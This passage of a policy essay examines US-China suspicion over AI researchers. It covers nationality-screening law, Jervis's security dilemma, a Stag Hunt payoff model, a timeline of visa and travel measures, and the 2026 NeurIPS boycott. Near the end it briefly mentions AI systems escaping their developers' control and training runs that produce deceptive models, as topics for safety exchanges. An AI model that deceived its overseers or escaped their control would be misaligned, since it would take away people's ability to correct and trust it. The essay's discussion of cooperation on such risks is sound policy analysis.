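American law forbids many forms of screening by nationality. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. A 1986 amendment to the immigration laws also bars them from rejecting people because of their citizenship status. The amendment protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents, but not people on temporary visas. A company may therefore refuse to sponsor any H-1B workers, but if it refused only the Chinese ones, they could probably sue for national origin discrimination.

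Both laws make security exceptions only when the government has set a requirement. An employer can insist on citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires them for that job. Title VII also lets an employer reject someone who hasn't met a national security requirement set for the position by statute or executive order. A company with a classified contract can therefore turn away applicants who can't get a clearance. But a company can't turn applicants away just because it feels safer with American staff, so one that followed Maguire's and Luckey's advice for every job would be breaking the 1986 law.

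Several employers have gone wrong by misreading export rules. The Justice Department reached settlements with three of them:

| Employer | What it did | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clifford Chance, a law firm (2018) | Restricted work on a document review to US citizens | $132,000 |
| Honda Aircraft (2019) | Published job advertisements with unlawful citizenship requirements | $44,626 |
| General Motors (2023) | Required permanent residents to show a foreign passport before starting work | $365,000 |

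Export rules treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum like citizens, so employers can comply without excluding or burdening them. But the penalties for discriminating against these groups are small compared with those for breaking export law, which can include millions of dollars in fines and prison sentences, so a cautious company lawyer has reason to exclude too many people rather than too few. Federal enforcement has also become less consistent. In 2023, the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to hire them, but the department dropped the case in February 2025.

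Most leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to check a candidate's background must tell the candidate, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that federal agencies could do the sensitive part of the screening under NSPM-11 and give the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for a few defined jobs.

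Lyons has a point about spies, who could learn from a report how investigators had found them. But in the example above, 250 of the 254 people on the list are innocent, and someone who doesn't know why she failed a check can't explain that the "undisclosed employer" belongs to another person with the same name. The government already has a compromise for its own staff, who generally receive a written statement of the reasons if they are refused a security clearance, with any classified details removed, and can appeal. An AI company that accepted federal recommendations without a similar procedure would give its engineers fewer rights than the government gives people who handle military secrets.

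## Does treating researchers as a security risk make the United States and China more suspicious of each other?

An American agency that screens Chinese engineers closely may only want to catch thieves, but officials in Beijing can't see its motives and may conclude that it wants to hold China back. American officials have the same difficulty judging China's recruitment programs and travel restrictions. Since 2018, security measures have clearly damaged trust between American and Chinese scientific institutions. There is less evidence that the two governments restrict researchers in response to each other, since many of their measures have other causes.

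### Why protection can look like hostility

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two states that both want to keep what they have can still become enemies. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but states often can't protect themselves without alarming other states. Britain needed a large navy before the First World War to guard its shipping, but the same ships could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever British leaders intended.

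Two conditions determine how severe this security dilemma is: whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether other states can tell the two apart. Jervis combined them into four possible worlds:

| | Attack is easier | Defense is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Protective and hostile measures look alike | Most dangerous: even peaceful states behave like aggressors | Tense, but careful states can all be fairly safe |
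| They look different | Aggression is possible, but others get a warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 resembled the most dangerous world, and that most of history resembled the tense but manageable one.

Leaders make the problem worse when they don't notice it. A government that knows its own aims are peaceful tends to assume everyone else knows this too, so it treats their objections as a sign of guilt. In 1949, Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. Acheson agreed and quoted the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

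American investigators could have drawn the same conclusion when Chinese institutions stopped naming members of the Thousand Talents Plan, even though the institutions had an innocent reason to withhold the names, which was to protect their recruits from prosecution.

Jervis also warned of the opposite mistake, that people who worry about the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbor, as British leaders did when they tried to satisfy Hitler's grievances in the 1930s. He identifies the conditions under which China and the United States would each find it hard to judge whether the other is merely insecure, but his argument can't settle whether either country is.

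### Recruitment, screening and travel limits

Some ways of protecting AI research are largely harmless. For example, a rule that two people must approve any copying of a company's model weights applies to its American staff too and takes nothing from China.

Visa bars are harder to interpret. A rule that keeps out graduates of Beihang University could protect American laboratories from spying, deprive China of well-trained scientists, or do both, and its text would be the same in each case. Recruitment is the measure most like an offensive weapon. When a Chinese company hires an engineer from Google, American officials can't easily tell whether it wants her skill or Google's secrets. Chinese officials have the same problem when an American company hires from Alibaba.

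Exit restrictions look more defensive, because a Chinese engineer who has to stay in Hangzhou takes nothing from the United States. But governments can use them for other purposes. China, for example, stopped the founders of Manus from leaving while it was reviewing an American company's purchase of their business.

Taking tacit knowledge is also easier than guarding it, since an employer can't lock up what an engineer remembers. By both of Jervis's conditions, competition for the leading researchers is close to his most dangerous world. The stakes are usually lower than in war, though. Jervis argued that states that can survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before they react, and an American laboratory that loses an engineer to a Chinese competitor normally still has its training recipe. But officials who believe a lead of a few months in AI could decide the balance of power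 will feel less able to wait.

Researchers also differ from missiles and computer chips because they can choose where to go, so a scientist whom the United States treats as a suspect may move to Beijing. An American restriction can therefore strengthen China even as Chinese officials condemn it. In that case, the restriction makes China more suspicious because of what it seems to show about American intentions, without making China any less safe.

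Chinese restrictions can backfire in the same way by discouraging scientists abroad from coming home. Many Chinese researchers already have doubts about working in China. ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025) notes that complaints about the state of Chinese science are common in the online forums they use.

### A two-country example

Suppose that the United States and China each decide whether to stay open to the other's researchers or restrict them. The numbers are invented, and higher ones are better:

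| A country's choice | If the other stays open | If the other restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Stay open | 4 | 0 |
| Restrict | 3 | 2 |

The United States and China do best if both stay open, because they gain from each other's students and ideas. But a country that stays open alone gets nothing in return for what its rival learns from it. Jervis calls this kind of situation a Stag Hunt, after a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone cooperates, so a hunter who doubts the others will chase a rabbit instead.

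Let *p* be the probability American officials assign to China staying open. Staying open is then worth 4*p* to the United States on average, and restricting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Staying open is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

If American officials put the probability at 75%, they expect 3 points from openness and 2.75 from restriction, so they stay open. Suppose a newspaper then reports that a Chinese spy has worked at an American laboratory, and their estimate drops to 60%. They now expect 2.4 points from openness and 2.6 from restriction, so they restrict, although neither country's interests have changed and the report may be false.

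Chinese officials who read the same report may expect Washington to restrict, which gives them a reason to restrict first. If American officials expect this, their estimate falls well below 60%. Each country then gets 2 points, although both would have preferred 4.

Changing one number at a time shows what the result depends on:

| Change | Openness pays if the other is likely enough to stay open |
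|---|---|
| None | At least 67% |
| Staying open alone gives 1 instead of 0 | At least 50% |
| Staying open alone gives −4 | At least 86% |
| Restricting alone gives 5 instead of 3 | Never |

Better security inside laboratories would have the effect shown in the second row. A country would lose less if its rival took advantage of it, so it could stay open with less trust in that rival. The third row describes a government that thinks losing its lead in AI would be a disaster.

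If restricting alone gives 5 points, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each country does better by restricting whatever the other does. Promising to stay open doesn't help, because a country that believed the promise would have even more to gain by restricting. Jervis notes that repeating the game can change these incentives. If one country breaks the agreement and the other restricts from then on, the first gains 1 point once and loses 2 in every later round. Even if each round mattered only half as much as the one before, the later losses would add up to 2 points, twice the gain. Repetition helps only if each country can see what the other is doing and its leaders expect their successors to keep the same policy.

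For students and most university researchers, the first version fits better. The United States would lose many future scientists by restricting alone, because 83% of recent Chinese doctoral graduates stayed. China would lose training and contacts abroad that its companies still use. The value of 0 for staying open alone is probably too low for the United States, which kept 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers over six years of active Chinese recruiting. If staying open alone were worth more than 2, the United States would do better by staying open whatever China did.

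The second version may fit the few hundred people who can train the best models, at least from Beijing's point of view. If China restricts travel only for them, it keeps their know-how and can still hire from American laboratories. If Chinese officials see it this way, they will keep these restrictions no matter how welcoming American policy is.

### What each side did, and why

If restrictions spread as they do in the Stag Hunt, officials should often justify new measures by pointing to the other country's. These are the main measures since 2018 that affect researchers:

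| Date | Measure | Stated or reported motive | Did it refer to the other side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | US: China Initiative | Theft of trade secrets | Yes, to Chinese spying and recruitment |
| June 2019 | China: warning about studying in the United States | "Risks" to students | Yes, to US visa refusals |
| May 2020 | US: Proclamation 10043 | Military use of American research | Yes, to "military-civil fusion" |
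| March 2025 | China: advice to AI leaders to avoid the United States | Leaks and possible detention | Yes, according to unnamed sources |
| May 2025 | US: plan to revoke Chinese students' visas | Party ties and "critical fields" | Yes, to the Communist Party |
| March 2026 | China: boycott of NeurIPS by a national science association | Rights of Chinese scholars | Yes, to US sanctions |
| May 2026 | China: travel approval for some AI staff at private companies | Keeping strategic know-how | No public explanation |
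| July 2026 | US: fixed terms for students and journalists | Fraud, espionage and overstays | Not as a response to a Chinese measure |
| September 2026 | China: new exit rules | "National sovereignty, security, and development interests" | Not in the stated aims |
| October 2026 | US: sanctions on a start-up and its investors | Theft from Google | Yes, to the Ding case |

American officials usually cite what they say China does, such as stealing secrets or diverting research to its military, while Chinese officials more often cite American restrictions. None of the American measures in the table was a response to a Chinese limit on travel, so the record looks more like a dispute over who started the conflict than like two states copying each other's restrictions.

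The order of events is weak evidence by itself that one government was reacting to the other. In 2025 and 2026 the two governments acted so often that nearly every measure followed one by the other side within months. China published its exit rules in July 2026, the same month the United States announced its fixed terms for students, but a government would need much longer than a month to draft such rules.

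The 2019 warning was more clearly a response. It came as Chinese data showed more visa refusals for students with government funding, according to ChinaFile's *How Should the U.S. Government Treat Chinese Students in America?* (2019). That summer, the State Department's top education official, Marie Royce, gave a speech called "The United States Welcomes Chinese Students". The speech did little to reassure Beijing while consulates were turning students away, and three years later a Chinese spokeswoman quoted its welcome to accuse the United States of hypocrisy.

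### The NeurIPS dispute

The quickest exchange began with a conference rule rather than a government decision. On March 23, 2026, the organizers of NeurIPS published a handbook that linked to a broad US government database of organizations under sanctions. The Wire China (2026) reported that this seemed to ban those organizations and their collaborators from the conference. The banned organizations would include dozens of Chinese entities, such as the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* also lists Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

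Senior Chinese researchers resigned in protest, and the China Computer Federation, a professional body, urged its members to stay away unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global (2026). On March 27, the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, joined them. In its *Statement* (2026), the association said it would stop funding travel to NeurIPS 2026 and spend the money on Chinese conferences, or on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. It would also stop counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as major achievements when researchers applied for its project money. The association accused the organizers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026).

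The organizers withdrew the rule after four days and apologized. The Wire China found that the damage lasted longer and that the episode strengthened the argument in China for a separate system of conferences. In a post quoted by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, one critic who welcomed the correction still disliked living in a world where academic publishing was "subject to unilateral U.S. control".

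This dispute is the best example of the process Jervis described. The organizers were trying to obey American law, many Chinese researchers saw an attempt to exclude them, and their institutions responded with a restriction of their own. Correcting the mistake didn't restore trust as quickly as the mistake had damaged it. But the dispute was between scientific bodies, and its effect on government policy is unclear. The dispute may also distort the next count of leading researchers. If fewer people in China submit papers to NeurIPS, China's share will fall even if it has as many good researchers as before.

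### What Beijing threatened

In July 2026, China's foreign ministry seemed to threaten retaliation for the new American student visa rule. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, called the changes discriminatory and said that China reserved the right to respond, according to *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026). In the same article, a Chinese student planning a doctorate in computer science in the United States said the rule left him with a dilemma.

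Lin's threat of "reciprocal countermeasures" was probably about journalists. According to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to protect lawful rights, interests of Chinese journalists* (2026), he made it when a reporter asked about shorter visas for the press, after saying that the rule broke a 2021 media agreement between the two countries. Xinhua's first, shorter report, *China urges U.S. to revoke discriminatory policies against Chinese journalists immediately* (2026), also connects the threat only to journalists. But Lin did criticize American limits on "people-to-people exchanges" in general, which would include students.

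Retaliating in kind is also easier with journalists than with researchers, because each country hosts the other's reporters and can shorten their visas. China has few American AI researchers to restrict, so if Beijing wanted to retaliate, it would have to restrict its own citizens or choose another field, such as minerals or trade.

Beijing objected again in October, to research security rules at American universities. The Defense Department can deny research money to American universities with ties to foreign institutions on its public 1286 list. On October 19 the department announced that several universities had dealt with such ties. China's commerce ministry said that this forced American institutions into "taking sides" and would damage American science, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026). The ministry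 promised "necessary steps" without naming any. CNA's *China says US should stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026) reports that the funding restrictions affected dozens of Chinese universities.

Beijing's complaints about American restrictions are a poor measure of suspicion, because complaining carries little risk and may encourage scientists to come home, whatever officials believe. The evidence is better on the American side, where the experiment by Furnas and colleagues found less support for proposals with Chinese partners. That result shows suspicion at one time, but not whether any Chinese measure had increased it. Chinese officials seldom answer independent surveys, so researchers can't make the same comparison on the Chinese side.

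### What happened when the China Initiative ended

If American pressure makes Beijing more suspicious, reducing that pressure should make it less so. The end of the China Initiative in February 2022 is a weak test of this.

Chinese officials kept criticizing the China Initiative after the Justice Department ended it. In September 2021, a foreign ministry spokesman had called the program a tool to contain China (Zhou, *Washington urged to stop harming relations*, 2021). The day after it ended, another spokesperson, Hua Chunying, called it a "poisonous legacy" that should have gone long before and said it had poisoned trust between the two countries. At the same briefing, she condemned American officers for questioning and deporting Chinese students (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying’s Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2022*, 2022).

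State media presented the decision as a tactic. Global Times' *China urges US to end poisonous legacy left by Trump* (2022) cited experts who said the United States was still suppressing Chinese scholars and had made a goodwill gesture because of the crisis in Europe. Russia had invaded Ukraine that day, and one of the experts, Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thought Washington wanted China's help.

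China's conduct did not obviously ease either. The government kept recruiting through the secretive Qiming program, and by 2025 it was telling AI leaders to avoid the United States. But Beijing had some reason to think that little had changed. The law firm Dechert argued the same in *Department of Justice "China Initiative" Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* (2022), predicting that prosecutors would continue the program's more serious work. Proclamation 10043 also remained in force, and eight months after the Initiative ended, the United States sharply limited sales of advanced chips to China. Ending the Initiative was a small concession amid new restrictions, so it couldn't show how Beijing would respond to a large one.

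In the truce of November 2025, Beijing suspended its limits on citizens' work for foreign rare-earth projects. This is better evidence that China will relax a restriction on its own people. It also suggests that concessions may work better when the two governments exchange them, although Beijing may have wanted only the trade benefits.

### Deterrence and domestic control

Supporters of firm measures think the problem is theft rather than misunderstanding. When the China Initiative ended, Senator Tom Cotton said the Communist Party had "turned students and researchers studying in the United States into foreign spies" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton Statement on DOJ Termination of Its “China Initiative”*, 2022). His description fits only a few of them. But cases like that of the intelligence officer Xu Yanjun show that China does send people to steal technology, and reassurance would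 not have stopped him.

In remarks carried by the Lokmat Times, an Indian newspaper, Representative Mike Gallagher argued that Chinese theft "continues whether or not we choose to counter it". If he is right, American restrictions don't cause Chinese hostility, and removing them won't reduce it. But if China steals regardless of what the United States does, firmness doesn't deter it either. His claim therefore supports measures that block theft, such as limits on access to files, more than it supports punishing people as a warning to Beijing.

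Prosecution may still discourage people who want to steal for their own benefit. After Ding's conviction, FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, called for more investigations and closer scrutiny of research grants. Ding was later acquitted on the espionage counts, which makes his case a weaker example of someone acting for the Chinese state. Nobody has measured whether such convictions reduce theft. Ding began copying files three months after the China Initiative ended, but trade secret theft was still a crime, and nothing suggests that he was paying attention to Justice Department policy.

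China's travel restrictions also have causes largely unrelated to American security policy. Beijing controlled the travel of state employees long before it applied similar rules to private AI staff. The September 2026 exit rules cover far more than researchers. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a reprinted Globe and Mail article, describes alarm among ordinary citizens and foreign businesses. The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, as saying the rules gave the authorities a "wide remit". Another Singapore academic, Dylan Loh, thought they were meant to warn people against leaks in sensitive fields.

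The Globe and Mail also connects the earlier limits on AI engineers to fears that Western companies were hiring away China's best people. If those fears were the main reason, Beijing was responding to American openness and high salaries. A more welcoming United States could then lead China to restrict its researchers more, the opposite of what happens in the Stag Hunt.

Some American limits also have little to do with security. The $100,000 H-1B fee was mainly a labor measure, and Chen describes the fixed terms for students as part of a broader crackdown on immigration. Chinese officials may still see such rules as hostile, but the United States could not reassure them by changing only its security policy.

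These explanations account for more of the two governments' restrictions than mutual suspicion does. Suspicion matters most where a rule is vague and the people affected have to guess its purpose, as at NeurIPS, or where each side fears that the other will detain its people, as in China's 2025 travel advice. Suspicion has probably also made the restrictions harder to remove. By September 2026, each country was accusing the other of stealing the abilities of its AI models, and few politicians would want to defend a more open policy amid such accusations.

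### What could reduce suspicion

One proposal is for each government to publish a short list of the work it protects and leave everything else open. For example, the United States could restrict access to the weights of the most capable models and the methods for training them, but let researchers collaborate with anyone on ordinary machine learning. Restrictions would then be easier to recognize as protective. A researcher could see in advance whether a job was sensitive, and Chinese officials could see that the rule applied to Americans too.

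Beijing protests against the public 1286 list because it names Chinese institutions, so publishing a list isn't enough to reassure anyone. A list of protected work would cause less offense because it wouldn't accuse anybody. China's draft AI export controls are closer to this, though officials could also use them to stop engineers at the border. Any such list would tell spies what to look for, though they could probably guess most of it. The greater risk is that officials would keep adding to the list, because nobody blames them for protecting too much.

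Clear rules for lawful collaboration would be easier to adopt and would help even if the other country did nothing in return. The NeurIPS dispute might not have happened if the organizers had known exactly which sanctions applied to a conference. The US government settled a similar question in 2004, when, according to The Transmitter, the Treasury's sanctions office dropped a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from countries under embargo. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that publishes many journals, could then continue to review and edit work from countries such as Iran and Cuba. The government could also issue a ruling on what conferences, universities and companies may do with Chinese colleagues.

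China could make its travel approvals clearer too, but it has less reason to do so, because uncertainty also keeps cautious people at home.

The United States and China could build trust gradually through scientific exchange on AI safety, since neither country benefits if the other's AI system helps a terrorist or escapes its developers' control. Jervis recommended dividing a large bargain into small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats and each can see what happened before taking the next step. Researchers could begin by comparing published tests for dangerous behavior in AI models, then run the same tests on their own models and exchange the results.

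People who understand how to make a powerful model safe often also know how to build one. A conversation about why a training run produced a deceptive model might reveal some of the developer's training methods. The Chinese experts with the most to contribute may also be among those who need permission to travel, and their American colleagues may fear that accepting an invitation to Beijing will attract investigators' attention. Exchanges could start online or in a third country, with topics agreed in advance, but the most useful discussions would probably still be the hardest to get approved.

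The two countries could also help each other protect their models. Jervis notes that around 1960 some American analysts wanted the Soviet Union to put its missiles in hardened shelters, because a state that could survive a surprise attack would have less reason to strike first. In AI, better protection of model weights would reduce what each country loses by staying open, and would also keep dangerous models away from criminals. Neither government would want to show the other exactly how its defenses work, but they could share general standards, such as requiring two people to approve a transfer, without making their own laboratories easier to steal from.
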